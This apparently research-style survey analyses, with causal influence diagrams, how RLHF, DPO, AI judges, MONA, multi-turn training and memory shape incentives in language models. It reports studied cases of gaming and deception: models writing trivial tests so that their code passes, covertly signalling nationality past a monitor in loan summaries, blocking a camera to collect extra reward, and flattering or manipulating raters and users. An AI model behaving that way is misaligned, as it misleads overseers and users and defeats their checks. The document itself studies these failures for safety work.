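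The reward model would meet the condition only if it predicted how people would judge a reply that had informed them without misleading them. Ratings from people with an answer key approximate these judgments, and in the example they favour $a$ by 1.05 to 0.1. Comparisons by people who had only the text don't contain this information, and collecting more of them won't supply it.

### Mechanism nodes

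The frozen diagram therefore contains no control incentive on anyone's beliefs, although the policy writes $c$ only because of how such replies affected the labellers' beliefs. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to represent this dependence. It gives each ordinary node a mechanism node, which specifies how the ordinary node depends on its parents. The mechanism of a reader's beliefs is the function $f_B$, which determines how far a given text convinces them. The mechanism of the decision is the policy. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first would change the second, with all other mechanisms held fixed.

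The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but ice makes it slide the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right finds the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%, so the mouse learns to go right. If the cheese were usually on the left, the mouse would learn to go left. The diagram therefore has an arrow from the mechanism that places the cheese to the mouse's policy.

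An ordinary intervention in a causal influence diagram happens after the agent has fixed its policy. For example, if somebody moves the cheese for one trial after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse still goes right. A change to a mechanism instead applies throughout learning, so the policy can adapt to it.

Kenton and colleagues applied this idea to the recommender that earns predicted clicks. Developers commonly fit the click predictor to past users' behaviour. If people reacted differently to posts, those data would be different, and so would the predictor and the policy that trains against it. With a tilde for mechanisms, $O$ for the influenced opinion, $U$ for predicted clicks and $D$ for the choice of posts, the path is

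$$\widetilde{O} \to \widetilde{U} \to \widetilde{D}.$$

Kenton and colleagues say one can interpret this as goal-directed influence, since the recommender adapts to how its posts change people. They think Everitt and colleagues probably had a different kind of predictor in mind, for which the first arrow is absent. (Tom Everitt is an author of both papers.) Both designs have the same ordinary diagram, so an analyst can't use it to tell which one is safe. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is trustworthy only when no mechanism other than an agent's policy has an incoming arrow.

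An RLHF reward model breaks this rule, because its parameters depend on how labellers reacted to what they read:

$$\widetilde{B}'_1 \to \widetilde{R} \to \widetilde{Y}.$$

If confident prose had convinced the labellers in the example only half of the time, they would have rated $c$ at 0.5, the reward model would have favoured $a$, and the policy would have learned to write $a$. The policy adapts to how easily the labellers are convinced, even though it never observes them.

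But this path begins with the labellers, not later readers. The recommender diagram has one node for how people react to posts, which assumes that the people in the past data react like those the system will serve. In RLHF, labellers may be paid workers with a few minutes per comparison, while readers may be specialists who check what they read. The policy adapts only to the labellers, so how much it misleads readers depends on how similar the two groups are.

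### Trained networks and optimal agents

One objection to the whole analysis is that only optimal agents have incentives, whereas a trained network may be just a collection of learned behaviors that happened to score well.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. By this definition, the process that trains a network is an agent, but the finished network generally is not, because it no longer adapts. They compare this to a thermostat, which would carry on as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

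A claim about what RLHF rewards is therefore a claim about training. If different labellers would have led to a different network, the network's behaviour depends on what convinced the labellers, whether or not the network represents them. Ward and colleagues use the same reasoning to identify which part of a system decides. If people rewarded other behaviour, training would produce different weights, so there is an arrow from the feedback to the mechanism of the network's internals. The way those internals produce behaviour would stay the same, so there is no arrow from the feedback to the mechanism of the behaviour.

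This answers the objection that the network may not be an agent, but training may also fall short of the optimum. The theorems in *Discovering Agents* assume that agents respond optimally to every change in a mechanism and always break ties in the same way. Real training stops early and can only reinforce outputs that the network produces. If the network never writes $c$, the high score for $c$ has no effect.

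Retraining with different labellers can give stronger evidence that the policy depends on the labellers than that it doesn't. If the policy changes consistently over several runs, it depends on them, but a lack of change may only mean that the training was too weak.

Kenton and colleagues also describe the mistake of treating only part of a system as an agent. In an actor-critic system, a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. If the diagram treats only the critic as an agent, the path test finds no control incentive on the state of the world, even though the whole system acts to change it. Treating the actor and critic as one agent corrects this.

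Merging the reward model with the policy would not restore a control incentive on readers' beliefs, because a frozen reward model learns nothing from the policy's outputs. The two resemble a critic and an actor, but a critic keeps learning from the results of the actor's choices.

### Direct preference optimisation, AI raters and the drift penalty

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the policy to the recorded comparisons by minimising

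$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{+})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{-})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-})}\right),$$

where the formula omits the prompt. The two terms inside the brackets take the place of the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected outputs. In its basic form, DPO trains only on outputs that already exist, so the diagram has neither $\theta$ nor $R$. With no reward after the current output, there is no control incentive on anything. But the labellers' reactions still affect the policy, now without a reward model in between.

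If the comparisons cover every output and follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO and penalised training against a reward model have the same optimum:

$$\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi(a)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\; e^{(r(c) - r(a))/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model writes $a$ and $c$ equally often. With the score gap of 0.2, the trained policy writes $c$ 88% of the time if $\beta = 0.1$ and 55% of the time if $\beta = 1$.

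The penalty for drift adds an arrow from the starting model to the policy and removes none. It reduces the effect of the labellers' mistakes but preserves the starting model's flaws. If that model writes $c$ 90% of the time and better-informed labellers now favour $a$ by 0.2, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the trained policy still writes $c$ 55% of the time.

AI raters change the diagram more. Constitutional AI, for example, uses a language model to judge outputs against written principles. If such a judge scores the policy's outputs during training, its verdict lies on the path from output to reward, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the verdict. That path no longer contains human nodes, but people can still affect the judge's mechanism, because developers train judges on human writing and often on human ratings. If a judge has learned from this data to trust confident prose, it will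 carry that weakness into the policy's training.

In other designs, an AI system advises a person who still gives the rating. Ward and colleagues point out that the model in training then has an incentive to deceive both the person and the AI adviser.

| Source of the reward | What admits a control incentive | How human credulity can reach the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Live rater | rater's beliefs, judgment, reward | directly, during training |
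| Frozen reward model | score | through the reward model |
| DPO on recorded comparisons | nothing | through the comparisons |
| AI judge | judge's verdict, reward | through the judge's own training |
| Live rater with an AI adviser | advice, rater's beliefs, judgment, reward | directly, and through the adviser's training |

### Errors that no human would endorse

A policy can also earn a high score for an output that people would reject at once. Write $H(y)$ for the average rating that people in the labellers' position would give an output, and $V(y)$ for its true value on the same scale. Then

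$$r_\theta(y) - V(y) = \underbrace{r_\theta(y) - H(y)}_{\text{reward-model error}} + \underbrace{H(y) - V(y)}_{\text{rater error}}.$$

The example now includes a third reply, $g$, which repeats a phrase that happened to be common in winning answers. The scores for all three replies use the same scale as the human ratings.

| Reply | True value | Human rating | Score | Reward-model error | Rater error |
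|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, accurate and hedged | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.4 |
| $c$, confident and wrong | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| $g$, repeated phrase | 0 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

A policy that maximises the score writes $g$. Wen and colleagues list real cases of this, including a summarising model that learned to produce barely readable text because such text earned high automatic scores. They consider these failures less harmful than misleading people, because people can recognise and reject the bad outputs, and easier to learn, because training optimises the automatic reward directly. A policy trained only on that reward misleads people only if what it learns also works on them.

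The remedies are different. If developers collect comparisons that include $g$, the reward model will learn to score it at about 0.1. The best-scoring reply will then be $c$, because a more accurate reward model also reproduces the labellers' mistakes more closely.

The drift penalty likewise works better against $g$ than against $c$. Suppose the starting model writes $g$ once for every million times it writes $c$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the extra 0.5 in score raises that ratio about 150-fold, so $g$ is still very rare. Reply $c$ reads like ordinary text, so the starting model may already write it often.

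Some features can produce either kind of error. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) draws a diagram in which a response affects surface features that raise the reward model's estimate without changing what people truly prefer. His examples are length, bullet points and a confident tone. But a confident tone can also lead labellers to give higher ratings, in which case the reward model has predicted their ratings correctly.

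Researchers can distinguish reward-model errors from rater errors by showing high-scoring outputs to new people under the same conditions as the labellers and checking the outputs' quality separately. A low rating indicates a reward-model error, and a high rating for a bad output indicates a rater error. In Wen and colleagues' study, people's approval rose but correctness barely did, so by this test the trained models' outputs exploited rater error.

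The test classifies the output but does not show how the policy came to produce it. Chandna and colleagues suggest that major bugs made Wen and colleagues' training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. If so, those bugs may have caused training to reward persuasive arguments for wrong answers, even if no labeller had fallen for a similar argument. To find the cause, researchers could keep the reward model's design and inputs the same, refit it to ratings from people with an answer key, and train the policy again. If the new policy still misled people, the labellers' credulity could not fully explain why.

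## Conversations of several turns

If a conversation ends with the policy's reply, a policy trained against a frozen reward model gets no extra reward for changing what anyone believes. But real conversations usually continue, and each reply influences the user's next message, which the policy then answers.

### Two turns

The two-turn diagram joins two copies of the single-turn diagram through the user. The numbers on $C$, $Y$, $J$ and $R$ count turns, while $B_1$ and $P_1$ still stand for the user's beliefs and preferences after the first reply. The table assumes the user rates each reply and leaves out true quality.

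| Node | Arrows come from |
|---|---|
| $C_1$, opening message | $B_0$, $P_0$ |
| $Y_1$, first reply (decision) | $C_1$ |
| $B_1$, $P_1$, the user's state after the first reply | $B_0$, $P_0$, $Y_1$ |
| $J_1$, rating of the first reply, which sets $R_1$ | $B_1$, $P_1$, $C_1$ |
| $C_2$, the user's next message | $B_1$, $P_1$ |
| $Y_2$, second reply (decision) | $C_1$, $Y_1$, $C_2$ |
| $B_2$, $P_2$, the user's state after the second reply | $B_1$, $P_1$, $Y_2$ |
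| $J_2$, rating of the second reply, which sets $R_2$ | $B_2$, $P_2$, $C_2$ |

No node can admit both a control incentive and a response incentive for the same decision, but with two decisions, a node can admit a control incentive for one and a response incentive for the other. On the path $Y_1 \to B_1 \to C_2 \to Y_2$, the first reply can control the user's beliefs and the second can respond to them.

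Suppose a user asks about a diet, and the first reply praises their instincts about food. The user writes back with a firmer opinion, and the second reply earns a high rating by agreeing with it. The action-advice environment of Williams and colleagues had a similar sequence, in which the first reply encouraged a risky action and the user later reported how it went. But a tutor who explains fractions in one reply and builds on them in the next follows the same path in the graph, so the graph alone does not show whether the influence is harmful.

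### Analysing one decision at a time

The graphical tests cover only one decision, so an analyst who applies them to the first reply has to fix the policy that produces the second. This makes $Y_2$ a chance node and leaves $Y_1$ as the only decision. The analyst can then fix the first policy and test the second reply in the same way.

The choice of later policy doesn't affect the path test, but it can affect which first reply is best. Suppose a user asks for a running plan without saying how fit they are. Writing a plan earns a reward of 0.8, and the follow-up reply earns 0.6. Asking about the user's fitness earns 0.5, but the follow-up then earns 1 if the later policy uses the answer and 0.6 if it doesn't. Over both turns, writing the plan earns 1.4, while asking earns 1.5 if the later policy uses the answer and 1.1 if it doesn't.

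An analyst can fix the policy for the later reply in its current form to find out what the next round of updates will favour, or fix it at its optimum to find out what complete training would favour. Both are approximations, because the same network writes both replies and every update changes both. Treating the policy for the whole conversation as one decision avoids this problem but doesn't show which reply gains from the influence.

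### Three ways to reward a conversation

Developers often train the model by having it read a recorded conversation from a dataset and write the next reply. Only that reply receives a score. The model can instead converse with a person or a simulated user, and each reply then gets credit for its own reward plus all later rewards. Developers can also collect a single rating when the conversation ends.

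The next table shows which later nodes admit a control incentive for the first reply, assuming that the user gives the ratings and that replies can change preferences.

| Node | Next reply only | Sum over turns | One rating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B_1$, $P_1$, state after the first reply | yes | yes | yes |
| $J_1$, $R_1$, rating and reward for the first reply | yes | yes | does not exist |
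| $C_2$, next message | no | yes | yes |
| $Y_2$, second reply | no | yes | yes |
| $B_2$, $P_2$, state after the second reply | no | yes | yes |
| $J_2$, $R_2$, last rating and reward | no | yes | yes |

Scoring only the next reply removes every incentive that runs through the user's next message, but not the incentive to change what the user believes when they rate the current reply.

Summing rewards and rating at the end give almost the same answers, but they treat early objections differently. If the first reply annoys the user, the sum includes the low rating that reply got at the time, while a rating at the end reflects the annoyance only if the user still minds.

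A frozen reward model also protects users less over several turns than in a single exchange, because the user's message after the first reply is part of the model's input when it scores the second. The path $Y_1 \to B_1 \to C_2 \to R_2$ therefore admits a control incentive on the user's beliefs. The policy can earn a higher reward by leading users to write messages that are easy to answer well. Only the user's state after the last reply has no path to a score.

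The same path can also carry evidence of quality. In the earlier text-only example, the accurate reply $a$ earned 0.7 and the confident wrong reply $c$ earned 0.9. Suppose the user acts on the reply before writing back, and the second reply earns 0.7, or nothing if the user has discovered that the first was wrong. The expected total is then 1.4 for $a$ and $1.6 - 0.7q$ for $c$, where $q$ is the probability that the user discovers the error. The accurate reply earns more when $q$ exceeds about 29%.

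### MONA and training on one step

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method from Google DeepMind, keeps the short horizon and tries to recover some of the foresight that it loses. The reward for step $i$ is

$$r_i = r_i^I + r_i^A,$$

where $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Training maximises this reward for each action separately. In the running-plan example, an overseer could approve of the question about fitness because it should lead to a better plan, and the model would learn to ask it without receiving any credit for the second reply.

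Theorem 3.1 of *MONA* compares this with ordinary reinforcement learning. Write $a_i$ for the action and $s_i$ for the state it produces. Under ordinary training, every state $s_i, \dots, s_T$ and every reward $r_i, \dots, r_T$ admits a control incentive, because each later reward $r_j$ lies at the end of a path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

Under MONA, only $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ admit one. The later states still change, but no reward that counts towards $a_i$ lies beyond them.

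The result requires the overseer to form the estimate by judging the plan in advance. If they watch how the action turns out before approving it, the later states gain a path to $r_i^A$ and the incentives return.

The researchers also acknowledge that the model still has an incentive to manipulate the source of approval, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. They give sycophancy as an example of a problem MONA cannot solve, because sycophancy takes only one reply. In the conversation diagram, it is the path through $B_1$ to the first rating. Approval may make some of the rater's false beliefs more valuable to the model, since the rater now has to predict consequences as well as judge the text.

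#### Tests and loans

The researchers tested MONA on tasks where cheating takes at least two steps. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct but not for covering the problem. The code earned a reward for the share of those tests it passed. The researchers trained on 649 problems and ran each method ten times.

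After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the numbers 1 to 5, already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Both methods used the same rewards, but the MONA model earned less reward in training and did better on separate tests.

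The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected what it explored. Under MONA, the model could also still cheat in one step by writing code that merely returned the answers its tests checked for.

In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the application from the summary alone. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored -1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

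The model given ordinary training scored above 0.4 without triggering the monitor. It learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones, and its score fell sharply when the nationalities were swapped. The model trained with MONA scored roughly 0.4, and the swap made no difference to its score.

This experiment also shows how the two steps adapt to each other. Early in ordinary training, an untrained copy of Gemini could use the biased summaries nearly as well as the trained model, so the summaries relied on reactions the decision-maker already had. Later, the trained model used them much better than the copy. An analysis that kept the second step's policy fixed at its starting point would have captured the early behaviour but missed the coordination that developed later.

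The researchers then based approval on outcomes. They had a frozen model finish each case and used its result as the approval for the summary. The model again learned to convey nationality. Developers would create the same kind of path if they scored a chatbot's first reply by having a frozen chatbot complete the conversation with a simulated user.

#### The camera gridworld

In the third test, which takes more steps, an agent on a 4-by-4 grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then collect a reward of 1 for each of the two boxes. The agent loses 0.01 for each step.

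Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final results for a neural-network agent, taken from data that the original researchers released:

| Training | Blocked the camera to collect extra reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also corrected an agent that always cheated at the start of training. It stopped rewarding the agent for cheating, and it can't have worked merely by making the agent less likely to discover how to cheat, because the agent already knew how.

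The approval in this experiment came from a formula based on a policy that already solved the task properly. The agent could not mislead the formula, so the experiment did not test the incentive to mislead a human approver. Heath replaced the formula with learned approval in a small pilot study. The best calibrated version never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this low rate to insufficient training, since the pilot used at most 3,072 steps and the original experiment used about a million.

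### Rewards that change with the user

MONA is about which later rewards an action gets credit for. Long conversations also raise the question of whether those rewards should reflect the user's judgment at the start or at the end, because what the user wants may change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. The dynamic-reward version adds a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, which includes beliefs, preferences and emotions, and gives each value of $\theta$ its own reward function $R_\theta$. An action can change both the outside world and $\theta$. In the conversation diagram, $\theta$ corresponds to $B$ and $P$ together.

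The same conversation can then have several different totals. Over $H$ steps, real-time reward uses the person's view at each step, while final reward uses their view at the end to judge everything:

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Myopic reward counts only the current step, judged by the person's view before the action. (Judging everything by the person's initial view is another option, but it can lock in their initial preferences.)

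#### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first hates conspiracy theories, and he values being shown them at −100 and the system doing nothing at 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values being shown them at 100 and the system doing nothing at −100. If the system then does nothing for a step, he returns to his original state.

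Under real-time reward, showing conspiracy theories for $H$ steps gives a reward of $-100$ on the first step and $100$ on each later step, for a total of $100H - 200$. Doing nothing gives a total of $10H$.

| Steps | Do nothing | Always influence, real-time reward | Always influence, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 | 400 |

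Under real-time reward, influencing Bob increases reward only beyond two steps. Under final reward, it does so from the first step, because Bob never gives a rating while he still objects.

Carroll and colleagues list RLHF for language models under both final reward and myopic reward. It resembles final reward because people compare outputs after reading them, so the model can gain by persuading them first. It resembles myopic reward because each reply gets credit only for its own rating. In Bob's case, the two objectives favour different actions even over one step, since influence scores 100 under final reward and −100 under myopic reward, while doing nothing scores 10 under both.

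When a rater reads a reply and then scores it, final reward over one step describes the process better than the myopic formula, which would require a rating from the person as they were before reading.

Bob's case looks like manipulation, but the rewards alone are not enough to classify it that way. In a second example with the same rewards, an AI trainer nudges Diana to exercise. She dislikes the nudge while she is tired and welcomes it once she has energy. Many people would approve of the trainer but object to the system that influences Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure may not identify the right behaviour, even with complete knowledge of the rewards.

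#### A different definition of incentive

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's state develop differently from how it would if the system did nothing. The definition includes side effects. If a system earns reward only for acting randomly, and random actions happen to change people, it has an incentive for influence in this sense but no control incentive, because the changes in people do not affect its reward.

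The paper describes its definition as broader than earlier ones. It is broader for side effects, but it leaves out some control incentives. With two steps and real-time reward, the best policy does nothing and earns 20, so by the paper's definition there is no incentive to influence Bob. But if the system did nothing at the first step and Bob became a conspiracy theorist anyway, the total would be 110 or −90, depending on the second action. Bob's state affects the reward, so there is a control incentive on it, and in this case the best policy leaves him alone.

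Their definition also requires a baseline of doing nothing. For a recommender, this could be an unpersonalised feed, but it is less clear what doing nothing means for a chatbot when somebody has asked it a question.

### Do short horizons prevent influence?

Researchers have disagreed about whether limiting the optimization horizon, the number of later steps that count towards a decision's reward, prevents systems from influencing people. Krueger and colleagues argued in 2020 for keeping systems myopic, as did *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. But Everitt and colleagues gave an example of an incentive to influence people within a single step, and Chen suggested in a 2019 talk about YouTube's recommender that a longer horizon can remove some incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by describing three effects of the horizon.

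If changing a person's mind takes five replies, a system trained over only three cannot learn how to do it. Similarly, when researchers changed the camera gridworld so that the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, the agent began to cheat only at a longer horizon. But designers rarely know how many steps the shortest harmful strategy takes.

**Whether influence is worth its cost.** Bob needs only one step to become a conspiracy theorist, but under real-time reward the system recovers the cost only on the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible reward functions who cannot change back. If the best long-run average reward after influence exceeds the best without it, real-time reward favours influence over any sufficiently long horizon. The cost of the change occurs once, while the gain grows with every step. (Bob falls outside the theorem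 because he can change back, but the arithmetic is similar.)

Influencing a user can increase reward immediately but reduce it later, as clickbait does. Suppose an ordinary headline gets a reward of 2 and a misleading one gets 3, but a misled user trusts the site less, so every later headline gets only 0.5. The misleading headline is better for a single visit. Over two visits, starting with it gives a total of 3.5, while an ordinary headline followed by a misleading one gives 5. A longer horizon therefore removes the clickbait from the first visit but not from the last. Similarly, the user has no later turn in which to penalise the final reply of a conversation.

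YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a remedy for one kind of influence can encourage another. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that stops using clickbait when its horizon grows, but then has enough time to learn how to make users addicted. They also construct a case in which influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is odd.

*MONA* also acknowledges that a short-sighted agent can still begin a harmful multi-step scheme if the first step happens to earn immediate reward. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for the whole scheme, because a long scheme is hard to find by accident.

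In conversations, a short horizon removes the reward for preparing the user for later turns, but not the reward for persuading them within the current turn. It also removes the reward for asking clarifying questions and the penalty for an error that becomes apparent a turn later.

### Reward hacking in single-turn and multi-turn training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) make a direct comparison in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as a clinical counsellor against a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. They measured quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations.

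In the single-turn version, the model wrote the next reply in a recorded conversation. The reward-model score rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and many asked several questions at once or offered the patient a choice of two options.

The multi-turn version started from the same conversations, but another language model played the patient and the counsellor wrote up to four replies. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and training used the average score to adjust all the replies. This is close to summing rewards over turns. Baldo and colleagues thought this setup might reduce the problem, because the reward model could now detect when the counsellor was repeating itself.

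MindEval scores still rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing, and some of the same habits appeared, including stacked questions and two-option questions. In both versions, quality held up better when another model checked for such habits during training and penalized them.

The result fits the analysis of horizons, since adding later turns does not remove a flaw that is already rewarded within one reply. It is weaker evidence about influence over several turns. The training credited early replies for their effect on the patient's later messages, but Baldo and colleagues did not test whether the counsellor had learned to steer those messages. They searched for bad habits by looking for patterns that recurred across many replies, and this could easily miss steering that took a different form with each patient. A single average score for the whole conversation gives little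 indication of which reply was responsible for it, so training may be slow to find a strategy that depends on one early remark. Because a language model played the patient, any steering that training rewarded would have exploited that model's reactions, which may differ from those of a person seeking help.

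## Memory, returning users and repeated training rounds

A reply can affect rewards that arrive days or months after the conversation ends. The product may save notes about the user, the user may come back with different beliefs or habits, or developers may use the user's ratings to train the next reward model.

### Three paths out of a conversation

In the table, the numbers on the nodes refer to sessions or training rounds instead of turns. $M$ is the stored memory, and $\theta_2$ is the reward model that developers train on ratings from round 1.

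| What lasts | Path from the early reply | When the path exists | When training credits the early reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | $Y_1 \to M \to Y_2 \to B_2 \to J_2 \to R_2$ | The product saves notes that later replies read | Rewards from later sessions count towards $Y_1$ |
| The user | $Y_1 \to B_1 \to B_2 \to J_2 \to R_2$ | The change in the user lasts until the next session | Rewards from later sessions count towards $Y_1$ |
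| The reward model | $Y_1 \to B_1 \to J_1 \to \theta_2 \to R_2$ | Ratings of $Y_1$ help to train $\theta_2$ | Scores from $\theta_2$ count towards $Y_1$ |

The third column depends on the product and its users, and the fourth depends on the training algorithm. A control incentive requires both a causal path through the user to later reward and training that credits the earlier reply with that reward. If the path exists but training credits each reply only with its own session's reward, $R_2$ is not a utility node for $Y_1$. The reply still changes the user, but as a side effect. If training adds up rewards over several sessions but researchers reset the simulated user before each one, the early reply is credited with later rewards but cannot raise them by changing the user.

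This extends the theorem in *MONA* from steps to sessions.

### Flattery that pays in the next session

Suppose a candid reply earns 0.7. Flattery earns only 0.6, because the user finds it a little cloying, but it leaves them fonder of the chatbot, and they rate the next session 0.3 higher. If training gives the next session's reward a weight of $\gamma$, the totals are

$$\text{candid: } 0.7 + 0.7\gamma, \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6 + 1.0\gamma.$$

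Flattery earns more when $0.3\gamma > 0.1$, so it pays only if $\gamma$ is above one third.

When $\gamma = 0$, there is no control incentive on the user's later fondness. Any positive $\gamma$ gives the later reward some weight and creates the incentive. At $\gamma = 0.2$, for example, the candid policy's total reward would rise by 0.06 if the user came back as fond as flattery would have made them. Candour is still optimal at that value, and stops being optimal only when $\gamma$ exceeds one third.

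Not every user comes back. If half of them do, the benefit of flattery halves, and flattery is worthwhile only if $\gamma$ exceeds two thirds. If fewer than a third come back, it isn't worthwhile for any $\gamma$ up to 1.

Flattery might also affect whether people return. If training adds up rewards over sessions, each return visit adds 0.7. Suppose flattery has no effect on later ratings but raises the chance of a return visit from 50% to 70%. This adds $0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.14$ to expected reward before discounting, so flattery increases total discounted reward if $\gamma$ is above about 0.71. Training on the average rating per session would not reward the extra visits.

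### Memory as an information link

Memory also changes what a reply can respond to. Suppose a user mentioned a political opinion last month, and today's question gives no hint of it. The opinion affects how they will rate the answer, so it has value of information. Without memory, no path leads from the opinion to today's reply, so the opinion has no response incentive.

Giving the model its notes from last month adds an information link from $M$ to $Y_2$. This creates the path

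$$\text{opinion} \to C_1 \to M \to Y_2,$$

and the opinion now admits a response incentive. The link has to be informative. If a paid worker rates the reply without knowing the user's opinion, and the opinion doesn't affect what makes a good answer, the notes are useless to the model and the response incentive disappears.

In the earlier example of agreement, a matching reply earned 1 and a mismatched one earned 0.4. If the notes identify the user's opinion with accuracy $p$, a policy that matches it earns $0.4 + 0.6p$, compared with 0.7 for one that ignores it. At 90% accuracy, that is 0.94. Better notes also make it harder for the truth to win. If stating the true opinion earns a bonus $t$, correcting a user whose notes suggest the false one is optimal only if

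$$t > 1.2p - 0.6.$$

The bonus has to exceed 0.36 when the notes are 80% accurate, and 0.54 when they are 95% accurate.

In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, character notes under the heading "AI Memory" in the prompt served as the model's memory. The researchers wrote these notes in advance and the model could not add to them, so the experiments tested only how the model responded to memory.

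When the model's output becomes the memory, the model can steer its later replies through the path $Y_1 \to M \to Y_2$. The loan experiment in *MONA* was a small version of this, because in the second step the model could read only the summary it had written in the first.

### Studies of memory and sycophancy

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations with GPT-4.1 Mini from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without these conversations as context, and had a language model judge whether the advice was too agreeable.

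A short memory profile of the user increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout, but the full conversations increased its agreement by 25%. Neither significantly changed GPT-5.1's agreement.

Some of this effect does not depend on the particular user. Synthetic conversations also increased agreement, by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models may become more agreeable just because the prompt contains a long friendly exchange.

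The political part of the study is better evidence that the models responded to users' views. Two of the models explained political topics, and participants rated how closely each explanation reflected their own perspective. Context raised these ratings only when the model could accurately infer the participant's politics, and the increase was about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with plain chat history across five models. The memory systems made the models more sycophantic, and the step that extracts notes from the chat accounted for a substantial part of the increase. Both set-ups contain a path from the user's opinion to the reply, so the graph alone doesn't predict this difference. One plausible explanation is that the extraction step keeps "the user believes X" and drops the doubts or the argument around it.

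*PersistBench* (2026) counts a response to memory as sycophancy if stored beliefs or traits inappropriately bias the answer towards the user on a question that should get a neutral, factual answer whatever the user believes. This test resembles the fairness test for a response incentive, with a stored belief in place of race.

*OP-Bench* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy about facts, values and memories. Sycophancy about memories means confirming a memory that the system never stored. The false memory reaches the reply through the user's current message, not through $M$, so deleting the stored notes would not prevent it.

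These four studies tested finished models and did not train any on users' ratings. They show that memory can change replies, but not that training rewarded the change. If developers added memory to a model trained without it, the model might still become more agreeable because it had learned to agree with whatever its prompt contains.

### Incentives that the training set-up brings out

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a training set-up can reward long-term effects even when its designers set the weight $\gamma$ to zero.

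They call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is "revealed" to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" otherwise. A learner "pursues" the incentive if it behaves that way. Performance here can include later rewards that training does not credit, so an incentive can be present in this sense even where the diagram has no control incentive.

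One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the reward in this round by 0.5 and raises it in the next round by 1. The game has the same structure as the flattery example, with a threshold of one half instead of one third. The designers want the agent to consider only the current round, so an agent that keeps cooperating fails.

| Training set-up | Result |
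|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with later rewards weighted at zero | Passed |
| The same, plus population-based training | Often failed, even when selection took place after every round |
| The same, plus an outer loop that maximised total reward over several rounds | Could fail, but only when the outer loop counted more than one round |
| Q-learning with later rewards weighted at zero | Failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time |

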